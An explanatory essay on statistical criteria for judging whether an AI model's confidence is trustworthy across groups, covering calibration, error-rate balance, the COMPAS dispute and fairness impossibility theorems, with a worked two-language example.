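# Choosing among conflicting criteria for judging whether an AI model is trustworthy

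## What it means to call a model reliable, and how reliability is measured

People who rely on an AI model need to know how much to trust its answers, and evaluators have several statistical tests that can help. One compares the model's stated confidence with how often it is right. Another compares its errors across different users, and a third measures how well its confidence separates right answers from wrong ones. Many of these tests became prominent in a debate among statisticians and philosophers about when the risk scores used in courts and banks treat social groups fairly. If the outcome being predicted is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect predictor generally cannot pass every test at once. The same problem arises for a language model that answers better in English than in Tamil, so its evaluators have to decide which test should count most.

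### Accuracy, reliability and trustworthiness

Accuracy is the share of cases in a test that a model gets right. It doesn't show whether the failures fall in some recognisable kind of case. Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, make this point about agents, which are models that carry out tasks by taking actions with software tools. They measure consistency by running each task several times and averaging (2p − 1)² over the tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed. An agent that always solves half of its tasks and never solves the rest has an accuracy of 50%, and so does an agent that succeeds half the time on every task. The first scores 1 for consistency and the second scores 0, and only the first fails predictably enough for a user to plan around. Across 15 models and two benchmarks, Rabanser and colleagues found that recent gains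 in capability had brought only small gains in reliability, which they define broadly to include consistency, robustness, predictability and safety.

For comparing groups, reliability can be defined more narrowly as a success rate that holds over a range of cases stated as part of the claim. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026) argue in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* that a reliability claim needs a definition of failure, a description of the operating conditions and evidence gathered under those conditions, and that average benchmark accuracy does not provide all three. In one of their examples, a maintenance assistant retrieves an outdated procedure, the language model presents it as current, and a technician follows it. No single component has broken, and a benchmark score for the language model alone would not reveal the failure. A new prompt or tool can also change the system's behaviour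 enough to require new tests.

Two reliability figures for the same model can differ without either being a mistake, because they may use different definitions of failure. Pan and colleagues count a correct answer that rests on invalid reasoning as a failure of reasoning, and they count it as a success when a system notices that its reasoning lacks support and declines to answer. A benchmark that marks only final answers would count the first as a success and the second as a failure.

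Trustworthiness requires more than reliability. A model is trustworthy if there are good grounds to rely on it in cases that nobody has checked, including those that nobody will observe. A good record on tested cases is part of those grounds, but the user also needs reason to think that the new case resembles the tested ones and that the model behaves the same way when unobserved. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), part of a risk framework that the US standards agency is now revising, likewise treats reliability as necessary for trustworthiness and lists it alongside safety, security, transparency, privacy and fairness.

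Philosophers also distinguish trust from mere reliance. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Trust*, most of them take trust to be reliance "plus some extra factor", in Katherine Hawley's phrase, but they disagree about what the factor is. Annette Baier observed that we can feel betrayed when a person we trusted fails us, but only disappointed when an alarm clock breaks. For her, the extra factor was reliance on the other person's goodwill. *Generative AI is untrustworthy* (Pritchard, 2026) argues that generative AI, like the alarm clock, is something we can at most rely on, because a trustworthy informant must believe what it tells us and these systems do not understand their own output well enough to believe it. Pritchard acknowledges that this premise is open to dispute, but an evaluator does not need to settle it. The evaluator needs to establish whether relying on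 the model makes sense, which we can ask even of things that cannot be trusted, such as alarm clocks.

Pritchard's second argument matters more here because it applies to objects. Suppose a parachute opens 99% of the time, but a design flaw means that it nearly fails on every jump. Pritchard would not call it trustworthy, because it could so easily have failed. Pritchard thinks the same is true of generative AI, which usually gives true answers but can easily make things up. This seems too sweeping as a verdict on all such systems, because if a model's errors cluster among the answers it marks as doubtful, a user can avoid many of them. But the parachute example does show that a success rate is not enough to predict the next jump without some knowledge of why the earlier jumps went well.

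### Two settings and a running example

Every measure below compares a score with an outcome. In the first setting, the score is a model's confidence in an answer, and the outcome is whether the answer is correct. In the second, a detector scores a model's behaviour for signs of misconduct, and the outcome is whether the model misbehaved. Statisticians call the outcome they are looking for a "positive", even if it is unwelcome, so a correct answer is a positive in the first setting and misconduct is a positive in the second.

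A group's base rate is the share of positives among its cases. A group can be any set of cases that an evaluator compares with another, such as those from different users, languages, topics, tasks or deployments. For a model's answers, the base rate is the model's accuracy in that group. A developer can change this base rate, for example by raising the model's accuracy in Tamil, whereas in the courtroom the base rate describes the defendants and the maker of the score has no control over it.

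Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, distinguish three forms of confidence: the probability a model internally assigns to its output, the confidence it states in words, and behaviour such as hedging or refusing. These can differ within the same model, so a good result on one does not guarantee a good result on the others.

Consider a model that answers 1,000 questions in each of two languages and attaches a confidence of either 0.9 or 0.4 to every answer.

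| | Answers at 0.9 | Correct | Answers at 0.4 | Correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 800 | 720 | 200 | 80 | 80% |
| Language B | 200 | 180 | 800 | 320 | 50% |

An application that accepts only answers with a confidence above 0.5 is using 0.5 as its threshold. Discarding the other answers has the same effect as abstention, where the model declines to answer instead of guessing.

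### The measures

Each case has a confidence p and an outcome y, which is 1 if positive and 0 if negative. A threshold sorts N cases into four kinds: true positives (TP, correct answers that the application accepts), false positives (FP, wrong answers that it accepts), false negatives (FN, correct answers that it discards) and true negatives (TN, wrong answers that it discards).

| Measure | Formula | For a model's answers |
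|---|---|---|
| Base rate | (TP + FN) / N | Share of all answers that are correct |
| Predictive value | TP / (TP + FP) | Share of accepted answers that are correct |
| False positive rate | FP / (FP + TN) | Share of wrong answers that the application accepts |
| False negative rate | FN / (FN + TP) | Share of correct answers that the application discards |
| Calibration | Pr(y = 1 given p) = p, for every p | Of the answers at 0.9, 90% are correct |
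| Brier score | (1/N) Σ (p − y)² | Average squared gap between confidence and outcome; lower is better |
| Ranking ability (AUROC) | Pr(p⁺ > p⁻) + ½ Pr(p⁺ = p⁻) | How often a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one, with ties counting half |

The model in the example is perfectly calibrated in both languages. In A, 720 of the 800 answers with confidence 0.9 are correct (90%), as are 80 of the 200 with confidence 0.4 (40%). In B, the counts are 180 of 200 and 320 of 800, which give the same percentages. Predictive value is also 90% in both languages, because the application accepts only the answers with confidence 0.9. Someone who sees an accepted answer has the same reason to believe it in either language, although the model is right far more often overall in A.

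Real confidences take many values, so evaluators sort them into bins and report the expected calibration error: Σ (n/N) × |accuracy − mean confidence|, where n is the number of answers in a bin, N is the total number of answers, and the sum runs over all bins. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on how the evaluator draws the bins. A worse weakness is that a model can reach an error of zero by attaching its overall accuracy to every answer, as *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) notes. For example, a model that always states 0.7 and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help identify its mistakes.

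This defect does show up in ranking ability, which AUROC measures. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains AUROC as a bet that, when one correct and one incorrect prediction are drawn at random, the correct one has the higher confidence. AUROC is how often the bet wins, so 0.5 is no better than a coin flip and 1 is perfect. In language A, the correct answer is at 0.9 and the wrong one at 0.4 in 54% of draws (0.9 × 0.6). Another 42% are ties, which count as half, so the AUROC is 0.54 + 0.21 = 0.75. In B it is 0.66. AUROC has the opposite weakness, since it depends only on the order of the confidences. A model could add 0.1 to all of them and keep the same AUROC.

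The Brier score responds to both properties, so it is a useful summary but can't show which one is responsible for a poor result. For a calibrated model, an answer at confidence p adds p(1 − p) to the score on average, which is 0.09 at 0.9 and 0.24 at 0.4. Language A therefore scores 0.12 and language B 0.21, even though the model is equally well calibrated in both, because it is unsure of more answers in B. *ConfidenceBench* (2026) uses the Brier score to compare the calibration of 15 models on 200 questions and finds that the most accurate model is not the best calibrated. High accuracy tends to lower the Brier score by itself, so the finding suggests a real fault in that model's confidence, though the score alone cannot identify the fault.

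An evaluator can use each measure as a criterion for comparing groups by requiring it to hold in every group. Calibration within groups requires that Pr(y = 1 given p and g) = p for every confidence p and every group g, which is stricter than calibration overall. Suppose the 800 answers at 0.9 confidence in language A were right 95% of the time and the 200 in language B only 70% of the time. The model would be right on 760 + 140 = 900 of the 1,000 answers, so it would pass the pooled test though it is miscalibrated in both languages. Error-rate balance, also called equalized odds, requires the same false positive rate and the same false negative rate in every group.

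*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (Hedden 2021) states the fairness criteria in terms of expected rates, because observed rates can differ by chance. This matters in small groups. If a model's true success rate is 90%, its observed rate on 200 answers will fall between about 86% and 94% in 19 out of 20 samples, so a gap of a few points between two languages may be due to chance.

A single answer can belong to several groups with different success rates, such as Tamil questions, medical questions and questions from new users, and it is unclear which rate applies to it. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Multicalibration, a technical response, requires the model's stated probability p to be within a small tolerance of the actual success rate, Pr(y = 1 given p and g), for every group g in a large collection of overlapping groups.

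Actual models are less tidy than the one in the example. *Lost in Translation, Not in Confidence* (Du, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) tested 25 models that return a probability for each possible decision, using matched items in 14 languages. From English to Tamil, average accuracy fell by 7.8 points but average confidence fell by only 5.0, so the models were more overconfident in Tamil. The study also set a confidence threshold for each model so that 95% of accepted English answers were correct. With the same thresholds, only 90% of accepted Tamil answers were correct, which is twice the error rate. Ranking ability fell from 0.895 to 0.853, meaning that confidence was also worse at separating correct answers from incorrect ones.

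Developers seldom publish figures that would reveal such problems. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense reviewed public reports for recent releases from nine model families, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found dozens of benchmark results but no measure of calibration.

### The COMPAS dispute

The criteria came into open conflict in 2016 over COMPAS, a tool from the company Northpointe that estimates how likely a defendant is to reoffend. Courts across the United States have used it in decisions about bail, sentencing and parole. It draws on a questionnaire that does not ask about race, and it produces a score from 1 to 10. The news organisation ProPublica obtained the scores of defendants in Broward County, Florida, and compared them with arrests over the following two years. It treated any score above the "low" band, which ends at 4, as a prediction of reoffending. A positive in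 this case is a defendant whom the police arrested again. The counts in ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* give these rates:

| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| Not arrested again: low score / higher score | 990 / 805 | 1,139 / 349 |
| Arrested again: low score / higher score | 532 / 1,369 | 461 / 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
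| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Predictive value | 63% | 59% |

ProPublica concluded that COMPAS was biased against Black defendants. Among people who did not reoffend, the tool had given higher-risk scores to nearly twice the share of Black defendants as of white defendants, and among those who did, it had more often underrated the risk of white defendants. Northpointe replied that the tool's predictions were equally accurate for the two groups. As Hedden recounts, other researchers added that at each score from 1 to 10, roughly the same percentage of Black and white defendants went on to reoffend. This is a weaker form of calibration within groups, because a COMPAS score is not a probability, so the reoffending rate at each score can be compared between groups but not with a predicted rate.

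Hedden defines the false positive rate as the share of actual negatives that the tool predicts to be positive, and ProPublica computed it the same way. One passage of the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* instead divides the false positives by everyone the tool predicts to be positive, which gives one minus the predictive value. Calculated this way from ProPublica's counts, the rate is 37% for Black defendants and 41% for white defendants, so the disparity that started the dispute disappears.

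*ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) shows that a mistake in assembling ProPublica's data set inflated the overall rate of reoffending from 36.2% to 45.1%. The mistake shifted the predictive values but had little effect on the error rates. The false negative rate is calculated only from people who reoffended, and the false positive rate only from people who did not, so extra reoffenders in the data leave both nearly unchanged if their scores resemble those of the other reoffenders. Predictive values are calculated from both groups together, so they change with the base rate.

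ProPublica's central finding therefore still holds after the correction, and Northpointe's figures did not contradict it. ProPublica compared how the tool treated people with the same outcome, while Northpointe compared the outcomes of people with similar scores. Northpointe could not have satisfied both measures with a simple adjustment. If COMPAS had made errors at its overall average rates in each group, its predictive value, calculated from these counts, would have been 67% for Black defendants and 56% for white defendants, a gap almost three times the actual one.

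## Why the criteria cannot all hold at once

The model in the running example is perfectly calibrated in both languages, and 90% of its accepted answers are right in each, but its error rates differ widely. The application accepts and shows users 40% of the model's wrong answers in language A (80 of 200), compared with 4% in language B (20 of 500). It discards 10% of the correct answers in A (80 of 800), compared with 64% in B (320 of 500).

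This can happen even if the developer is careful, because the gaps follow by simple algebra from the difference in accuracy between the languages (80% versus 50%).

### Predictive value and error rates

Take N answers in one language, of which a share p are correct. The application accepts a share 1 − FNR of the correct ones, where FNR is the false negative rate, so it accepts pN(1 − FNR) correct answers. If PPV is the predictive value, each of these comes with (1 − PPV)/PPV wrong answers on average. Multiplying the two expressions gives the number of wrong answers that the application accepts. Dividing by (1 − p)N, the number of wrong answers in the language, gives the false positive rate:

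FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

This identity comes from Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*. It reproduces the figures above:

| | p/(1 − p) | (1 − PPV)/PPV | 1 − FNR | FPR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Language A | 4 | 1/9 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
| Language B | 1 | 1/9 | 0.36 | 0.04 |

Because the predictive values are equal, the ratio FPR / (1 − FNR) must be four times as large in language A as in language B. If the error rates were also equal, this ratio would be the same in both languages. No threshold or training method can therefore make both the predictive values and the error rates equal, unless the application accepts no wrong answers, which makes the ratio zero in both languages.

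In the COMPAS data, the base rates are 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. If predictive values were equal, the ratio of the false positive rate to the true positive rate would therefore be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants. Some critics thought ProPublica's cutoff of 4 was too low and proposed 7, but Chouldechova found a significant imbalance at 7 as well.

Predictive value differs from calibration, however. Suppose that half of the accepted answers in B had a confidence of 0.6 and the other half 0.9. A perfectly calibrated model would then get only 75% of its accepted answers in B right. The identity therefore does not show whether calibration itself conflicts with equal treatment of right and wrong answers.

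### Calibration and average confidence

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, settled a version of that question that involves no threshold. They considered three conditions: calibration within groups, balance for the positive class, and balance for the negative class. Balance for the positive class requires positives to have the same average score in every group, and balance for the negative class requires the same for negatives. The running example violates both balance conditions, because correct answers have an average confidence of 0.85 in A and 0.58 in B, and wrong answers average 0.60 in A and 0.42 in B.

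Their theorem is that all three conditions can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the prediction is perfect. The proof is short. Among answers at 0.9 in a calibrated model, nine in ten are correct, so the sum of their confidences equals the number of correct answers among them. The same is true at every other level of confidence, so the average confidence in a language equals the model's accuracy there. Now let x be the average confidence of wrong answers and y that of correct ones, and suppose that balance holds, so that x and y are the same in both languages. Then:

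Language A: 0.2x + 0.8y = 0.8

Language B: 0.5x + 0.5y = 0.5

Subtracting the second line from the first gives 0.3(y − x) = 0.3, so y − x = 1. Confidence lies between 0 and 1, so y must be 1 and x must be 0, which is perfect prediction. Any two unequal base rates lead to the same result. If the base rates are equal, the two lines are identical and many values of x and y satisfy them, including those of a model that attaches the shared base rate to every answer.

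The subtraction requires only that average confidence differ between the languages by as much as accuracy does. This condition, called base rate tracking, is much weaker than calibration.

An AI model predicts perfectly if it gives every correct answer a confidence of 1 and every wrong answer a confidence of 0, even if it is right only half the time in B. In principle, the developer could therefore avoid the conflict in two ways, by making the model better at distinguishing its correct answers from its wrong ones or by making it equally accurate across groups.

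Like Kenneth Arrow's theorem about voting rules, this result covers every possible method, and Kleinberg and colleagues point out that it applies equally to human judges. They also proved an approximate version, in which all three conditions can nearly hold only if base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. How large the violations have to be in a given case remains a practical question.

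### How large the conflict is

Elzayn and Goldin (2026), in *An Accounting Identity for Algorithmic Fairness*, answer it with an equation. They assume global calibration, which means that the score is calibrated over all cases pooled together, though not necessarily within each group. For outcomes that are either positive or negative, they show that:

weighted imbalance + weighted miscalibration = Brier score × difference in group share

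Imbalance is the gap between the groups' average scores, calculated separately for positives and negatives. Miscalibration is the gap between the groups' success rates at the same score. The difference in group share is one group's share of all positives minus its share of all negatives.

The gap for correct answers has a weight equal to their share of all answers multiplied by a(1 − a), where a is language A's share of the correct answers. The gaps for wrong answers and for each level of confidence have weights of the same form. A gap therefore counts most when it covers many answers and both languages are well represented among them.

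With 1,000 answers in each language, A supplies 800 of the 1,300 correct answers (61.5%) and 200 of the 700 wrong ones (28.6%), a difference of 0.3297. The Brier score over both languages is 0.165. The left side of the equation has these parts:

| | Gap, A minus B | Weight | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence of correct answers | 0.27 | 0.1538 | 0.0415 |
| Average confidence of wrong answers | 0.18 | 0.0714 | 0.0129 |
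| Success rate at the same confidence | 0 | 0.08 at each level | 0 |
| Total | | | 0.0544 |

The right side is 0.165 × 0.3297 = 0.0544, as it should be.

The proof uses covariances. In the example, the covariance between an answer's language and its correctness is 0.075. If the model is calibrated in both languages, its confidence must have the same covariance with language. But balance requires confidence to depend on language only through correctness, which would limit that covariance to at most 0.0206, because confidence separates right answers (average 0.746) from wrong ones (average 0.471) imperfectly. The remaining 0.0544 must be imbalance. If the developer gives up calibration within the languages, some or all of that 0.0544 can be miscalibration instead.

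Elzayn and Goldin call the total an "unfairness budget" and conclude that accuracy, meaning a low Brier score, and fairness are complements. With the groups' base rates held fixed, a more informative score shrinks the total and a less informative one enlarges it. Suppose the developer tries to treat both languages alike by giving every answer a confidence of 0.65, the overall share of correct answers. This removes the imbalance, but 80% of answers in A are correct and only 50% in B. The Brier score rises to 0.2275 and the total to 0.075, all of which is now miscalibration.

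Their experiments showed the same pattern. They trained four kinds of model on the COMPAS data with varying numbers of input features. As prediction error fell, so did the measured total, staying close to the predicted line. When they then applied standard methods for making models fairer, the methods that reduced one kind of violation tended to increase another and to raise the total by making predictions worse.

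Accuracy and fairness do not always improve together when the score is a model's confidence in its own answers, because the base rates can change. Suppose the developer improves the model only in language A, so that every answer in A has a confidence of 0.9 and 90% of them are correct. The model is better overall, and its Brier score falls from 0.165 to 0.150. But A's share of the correct answers rises and its share of the wrong ones falls, so the difference in group share grows to 0.476 and the total to 0.071. The conflict therefore gets worse. The total would fall to zero only if B's accuracy also rose to 90%.

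Even a total of zero does not guarantee equal treatment, because positive and negative gaps can cancel. For example, a model might be right half the time in each of two languages. In the first, it gives half of its answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other half 0.1. In the second, it gives half 0.6 and the other half 0.4. The model is calibrated in both languages, and since the base rates are equal, the total is zero. Yet the average confidence of correct answers is 0.30 higher in the first language, and that of wrong answers is 0.30 lower. These gaps cancel because they have equal weights, but speakers of the second language still get much less useful information. An evaluator should therefore report each gap separately.

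The equation takes this form only when outcomes have two values. Many evaluations give partial marks, and then the conflict can disappear. Elzayn and Goldin construct an example that is easy to restate in terms of essay marks. Suppose marks are spread evenly from 0 to 1, and the model predicts 0.25 for every essay in the lower half and 0.75 for every essay in the upper half. Let 10% of the lower half and 90% of the upper half be in language A and the rest in language B, with no further link between language and mark. The average mark is 0.7 in A and 0.3 in B. Although these averages differ and the predictions are far from perfect, the predictions are calibrated in each language, and essays with the same mark get the same prediction. The example depends on conveniently arranged data, and Elzayn and Goldin also give conditions under which the criteria again cannot all hold.

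### Keeping calibration and one error rate

A developer who insists on calibration can still try to equalise one kind of error across groups. Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, worked out when this is possible. For scores without a threshold, they define the generalised false positive rate as the average score of negatives, and the generalised false negative rate as one minus the average score of positives. In a calibrated group with base rate p, the generalised false negative rate is always (1 − p)/p times the generalised false positive rate, so the two rates can only rise or fall together.

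The method makes the score worse in the group with the lower error rate by replacing it with the group's base rate for a random fraction of cases. The scores stay calibrated because a random sample of the group contains positives at the base rate.

Suppose the model also answers 1,000 questions in language C. It gives 600 answers a confidence of 0.9 and the other 400 a confidence of 0.4, and 70% of the 1,000 answers are correct. Wrong answers have an average confidence of 0.50 in C, compared with 0.60 in A. If the developer replaces the confidence of a random half of C's answers with 0.7, the average for wrong answers in C rises to 0.60 and matches A. But the generalised false negative rate in C also rises from 0.21 to 0.26, further from A's 0.15.

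The method has a limit, because a calibrated score can be no worse for a group than one that gives every case the group's base rate. The method therefore cannot equalise either rate between A and B. The average score of wrong answers is 0.60 in A but can rise no higher than 0.50 in B. The generalised false negative rate is 0.42 in B but can rise no higher than 0.20 in A. Pleiss and colleagues hit the same limit when they tried to equalise the generalised false positive rate for COMPAS. On income data, they equalised false negatives between men and women, but this widened the gap in false positives.

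Pleiss and colleagues call their own solution unsatisfactory because it helps nobody and withholds information from people at random. They also prove that if the developer cannot improve the original scores, no calibrated alternative can meet the constraint with lower error rates. It is hard to see why speakers of C should accept less informative answers so that a statistic matches the one for language A. The better remedy, which they also recommend for COMPAS, is to improve the score for the group with the higher error rate.

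### Calibrated scores with equal decisions

People who use a score often care more about the decisions based on it than about its average. Reich and Vijaykumar (2020), in *A Possibility in Algorithmic Fairness*, therefore require the score to be calibrated and the decisions to have equal error rates, using the same threshold for everyone. Both requirements can hold at once even when base rates differ.

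A blog post, *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation*, gives an example with two groups. One has 40 positives and 10 negatives, and the other has 10 positives and 40 negatives. A classifier accepts every positive and a fifth of the negatives in each group, so the groups have equal error rates. In the first group, 40 of the 42 accepted cases are positive, and in the second group, 10 of the 18 are. If the accepted cases get scores of 40/42 and 10/18 respectively and all others get 0, the score is calibrated in both groups, and a threshold of 0.5 reproduces the decisions. The example is consistent with the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues because the average score of positives differs between the groups, at 0.95 in the first and 0.56 in the second. It is also consistent with Chouldechova's identity because the predictive values differ by the same amount.

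Reich and Vijaykumar show that decisions can come from a calibrated score with threshold t exactly when, in every group, at least a share t of the accepted cases are positive and less than a share t of the rejected cases are. The developer can then score each case by the share of positives among the accepted or rejected cases in its group, so that accepted cases score at least t and rejected cases score below it. The developer must still find decisions that meet this condition and have equal error rates across groups, which requires sufficiently informative data.

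The running example fails the test. Unless they accept every answer or none, any decisions based on the model's confidence that have equal error rates leave at most 69% of the accepted answers in B correct, while at least 73% of the discarded answers in A are correct. A calibrated score would have to rank those discarded answers above the accepted ones, so no shared threshold could produce these decisions.

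Calibration and equal error rates can sometimes both be achieved on real data. Using the COMPAS scores and a threshold of 0.54, Reich and Vijaykumar produced new scores that were calibrated and led to equal error rates for Black and white defendants. Pleiss and colleagues reported a failure for the same tool, but they were trying to equalise average scores, so the two results do not conflict.

In a second test, Reich and Vijaykumar used survey data to predict whether people would be able to pay their rent, mortgage and utilities, as a stand-in for loan repayment. The most accurate score led a simulated lender to approve 79.5% of creditworthy applicants with more education and 66.1% of those with less. Their method approved 72.7% of each group and raised the lender's loss from 0.517 to 0.532. Leaving sensitive features out of the data, a common alternative, lowered the approval rates to 60.3%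 and 51.8% and raised the loss to 0.591.

The method builds the scores around a particular threshold, which is a drawback for AI models. A developer who releases one model to a medical service and a trivia game cannot expect both to use the same threshold, and error rates that are equal at one threshold may be unequal at another. Reich and Vijaykumar can extend the method to a range of thresholds, but the conditions become stricter and the scores less accurate.

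### Allowing small differences

Evaluators rarely need two rates to match exactly. In *The Possibility of Fairness*, Bell, Bynum and colleagues (2023) allowed the false positive rate, the false negative rate and the predictive value to each differ by up to five percentage points between groups. They counted the combinations of rates that satisfy Chouldechova's identity within this tolerance and found many when base rates differed by less than 20 points. They found more when the base rates were close to 50% and when the predictive value was high.

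They then looked for solutions in five real data sets on exam results, school performance, loans, diabetes, and census topics such as employment. Of 32 combinations of a prediction task and a way of dividing people into groups, only three had no solution. One of these was a German exam where the base rates were 27% and 9%. A travel-time task had a larger gap, nearly 21 points, but its base rates were closer to 50%, and solutions existed as long as the classifier selected between 5% and 55% of people. For diabetes, where the base rates of women and men differed by 45 points, solutions existed only if the classifier selected between 5% and 10%.

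These results do not show how to train a model that meets the constraints. The search program knew every outcome when it looked for a set of people who would satisfy the constraints. Bell and colleagues infer that a model could select those people, since some function always picks them out, but a model that has to predict the outcomes may be unable to find them. Bell and colleagues also did not require calibration at every score.

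A gap of five percentage points can also hide a large relative difference. Suppose an application accepts half of the correct answers in both A and B, and that 95% of accepted answers are correct in A and 90% in B. Chouldechova's identity implies that it accepts 10.5% of wrong answers in A and 5.6% in B. Every gap is within five points, yet an accepted answer is twice as likely to be wrong in B, and a wrong answer is nearly twice as likely to be accepted in A. Even these figures require the model's confidence to be more informative than it is in the running example.

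The finding is still encouraging for moderate differences in accuracy. Du and colleagues measured an average drop of 7.8 points from English to Tamil, which is well inside the range where Bell and colleagues usually found solutions. It would be a mistake to cite an impossibility theorem as an excuse for a large gap in error rates without first checking how much of the gap the base rates force.

### Why a longer checklist does not settle the matter

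*The Pokémon Theorem* (Matsui Smola and Smola, 2026) proves that no finite list of tests can certify that a model treats two groups equally while the groups' data differ. Even if the model passes every test an evaluator has chosen, some criterion not on the list will always show a difference. Unlike the theorem of Kleinberg and colleagues, this result holds even when base rates are equal.

An evaluator can check that the share of answers with confidence above 0.5 is the same in two languages, then repeat the check at 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8. Even if the shares match at every threshold, the confidence distributions may still differ between 0.6 and 0.7. Adding a check at 0.65 narrows the intervals where they can differ, but no finite number of checks removes them all.

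In the general proof, Matsui Smola and Smola represent the difference between the groups' data as a vector in a space with infinitely many dimensions. Each criterion measures the vector's length in one direction. If every measurement is zero, the vector is perpendicular to all the listed directions, but it is not itself zero. Its own direction is then a criterion that the groups fail.

The result assumes that there are two groups and that each criterion compares an average between them, though the argument extends to error rates, calibration and some ratios such as predictive value. The data must also be able to take infinitely many values for every finite list of criteria to miss some difference between the groups. If there are only a few possible values, a short list is enough to detect any difference. In the running example, confidence is always 0.9 or 0.4, so comparing the share of answers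 at 0.9 is enough to show whether confidence has the same distribution in both languages.

An evaluator can also shrink the largest difference that could remain hidden by adding criteria one at a time, each covering the unchecked direction in which the data vary most. On the COMPAS data, Matsui Smola and Smola used two such criteria, and the remaining difference was too small for them to measure.

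The main reservation about the theorem is that any difference between the distributions counts as unequal treatment, and questions in Tamil and English will always differ in something, such as length or topic. The criterion that the model fails may be one that no user has reason to care about, and Matsui Smola and Smola accept that its importance depends on the application. A short list of tests can still be useful, but their result means that passing it supports only claims about those tests and whatever follows from them, so the evaluator needs a reason for choosing each one.

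## The case for calibration and what it leaves out

*On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, by Brian Hedden, is an influential philosophical defence of calibration within groups. Hedden argues that a score should carry the same evidential weight no matter whom it concerns. He also offers a thought experiment about coins, meant to show that fairness requires none of the rival criteria. Hedden's subject was predictions about people, so evaluators need to check each step before applying it to a model's answers.

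### The same evidence for everyone

The first argument runs as follows:

1. People use a score as evidence about a case whose outcome they don't yet know.
2. A fair score gives them equally strong evidence about any two cases that share it, whichever groups those cases belong to.
3. The evidence is equally strong only if the share of positives at that score is the same in every group.
4. A fair score must therefore have the same share of positives, at each value, in every group.

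Suppose answers with a confidence of 0.9 are right 95% of the time in language A and 70% of the time in language B. Anyone who knows this has to read the same number differently in each language. Hedden thinks such a score seems to treat people differently because of their group.

The conclusion is slightly weaker than calibration within groups. If answers given with 0.9 confidence were right 70% of the time in both languages, that score would be equally good evidence in each, but the confidence would still be too high. Hedden accepts that fairness may require only that the shares of right answers be equal, and that whether the score matches the share is a matter of accuracy. Both matter for a model's stated confidence, because most users will take 0.9 to mean a 90% chance.

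Step 3 is close to a definition. Step 2 is the one critics dispute. A separate difficulty is that every case belongs to many groups, and a score may give equal evidence across some of them but not others.

### Who loses when a score is miscalibrated

*Is calibration a fairness requirement?* (Loi and Heitz, 2022) tests step 2 with two invented cases, asking in each whether anyone ends up worse off.

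In the first case, a service tells users how likely they are to enjoy a film. Watching a film is worth 1 if the user enjoys it and −1 if not, and skipping it is worth 0. Watching a film with probability p of enjoyment is therefore worth p − (1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average, so the user should watch whenever p is above 0.5. If the true probabilities range evenly from 0 to 1, a user who follows this rule gains an average of 0.25 per film. The service's scores are calibrated for women but not for men, so Ann gains the full 0.25, while Bob gains less because he watches some films he should skip and skips some he should watch.

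Some miscalibration wouldn't change Bob's choices. If the true probability is 0.7 and the service reports 0.9, he watches the film either way. But another man might have a book at home worth 0.5 to him, so that a film is worth watching only if p is above 0.75. The same false report would lead him to watch the film when he would be better off reading. Equalising the number of bad choices between men and women wouldn't help either, because some mistakes are worse than others. If men mistakenly watch films with a true probability of 0.1, they lose 0.8 each time, while women who mistakenly watch films at 0.4 lose only 0.2.

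In the second case, a judge sees only the labels "high risk" and "low risk" and detains everyone labeled "high risk". Loi and Heitz count one unit of harm for each detained defendant who would not have reoffended. The labels are based on different thresholds for men and women, chosen to make the error rates equal. Because men and women reoffend at different rates, "high risk" is stronger evidence about one sex than about the other. Loi and Heitz argue that this is not unfair, because men and women who would not reoffend face the same chance of detention.

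This case is less convincing than the first. The harm is equal only among people who would not reoffend. If the false positive rate is 30% for both sexes, and 50% of men and 20% of women would reoffend, the judge wrongly detains 15 of every 100 men and 24 of every 100 women. The probabilities behind the labels may also be perfectly calibrated for both sexes. Loi and Heitz answer, correctly, that the label decides a defendant's fate, but that makes the case an objection to equal predictive value more than to calibrated probabilities. They also define unfairness narrowly, as discrimination that leaves a socially important group worse off, and allow that miscalibration might be wrong for other reasons.

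The two cases differ in who acts on the score. Someone who asks a model a medical question and decides whether to believe the answer is in the same position as Ann and Bob. If the model's confidence is inflated in Tamil, Tamil speakers will make worse decisions about their own lives. A company that uses a model to screen job applicants is closer to the judge. Loi and Heitz suggest that calibration is the natural requirement in the first kind of case, which includes most conversations with a language model.

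### An objection from hiring

Lippert-Rasmussen, in *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, argues against step 2 with an example that involves no algorithm. 500 men and 500 women apply for a job. Past sexism has kept women from gaining experience, so 180 of the men are qualified but only 20 of the women. The hiring committee correctly identifies 90% of qualified applicants and 90% of unqualified ones, whatever their sex. It approves 194 men, of whom 162 are qualified (84%), and 66 women, of whom 18 are qualified (27%).

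The committee's approval is much stronger evidence that a man is qualified than that a woman is. Yet its error rates are 10% for both sexes, and researchers would find no bias in an audit study, where they send out identical applications under male and female names and compare the responses. Lippert-Rasmussen thinks most of us would accept that result. Even if the committee gave every man five extra points, an approved man might still be more likely to be qualified than an approved woman, and it would be odd for men to complain of bias against them. Lippert-Rasmussen finds no morally relevant difference between hiring and sentencing, so he concludes that fairness does not require calibration in court either.

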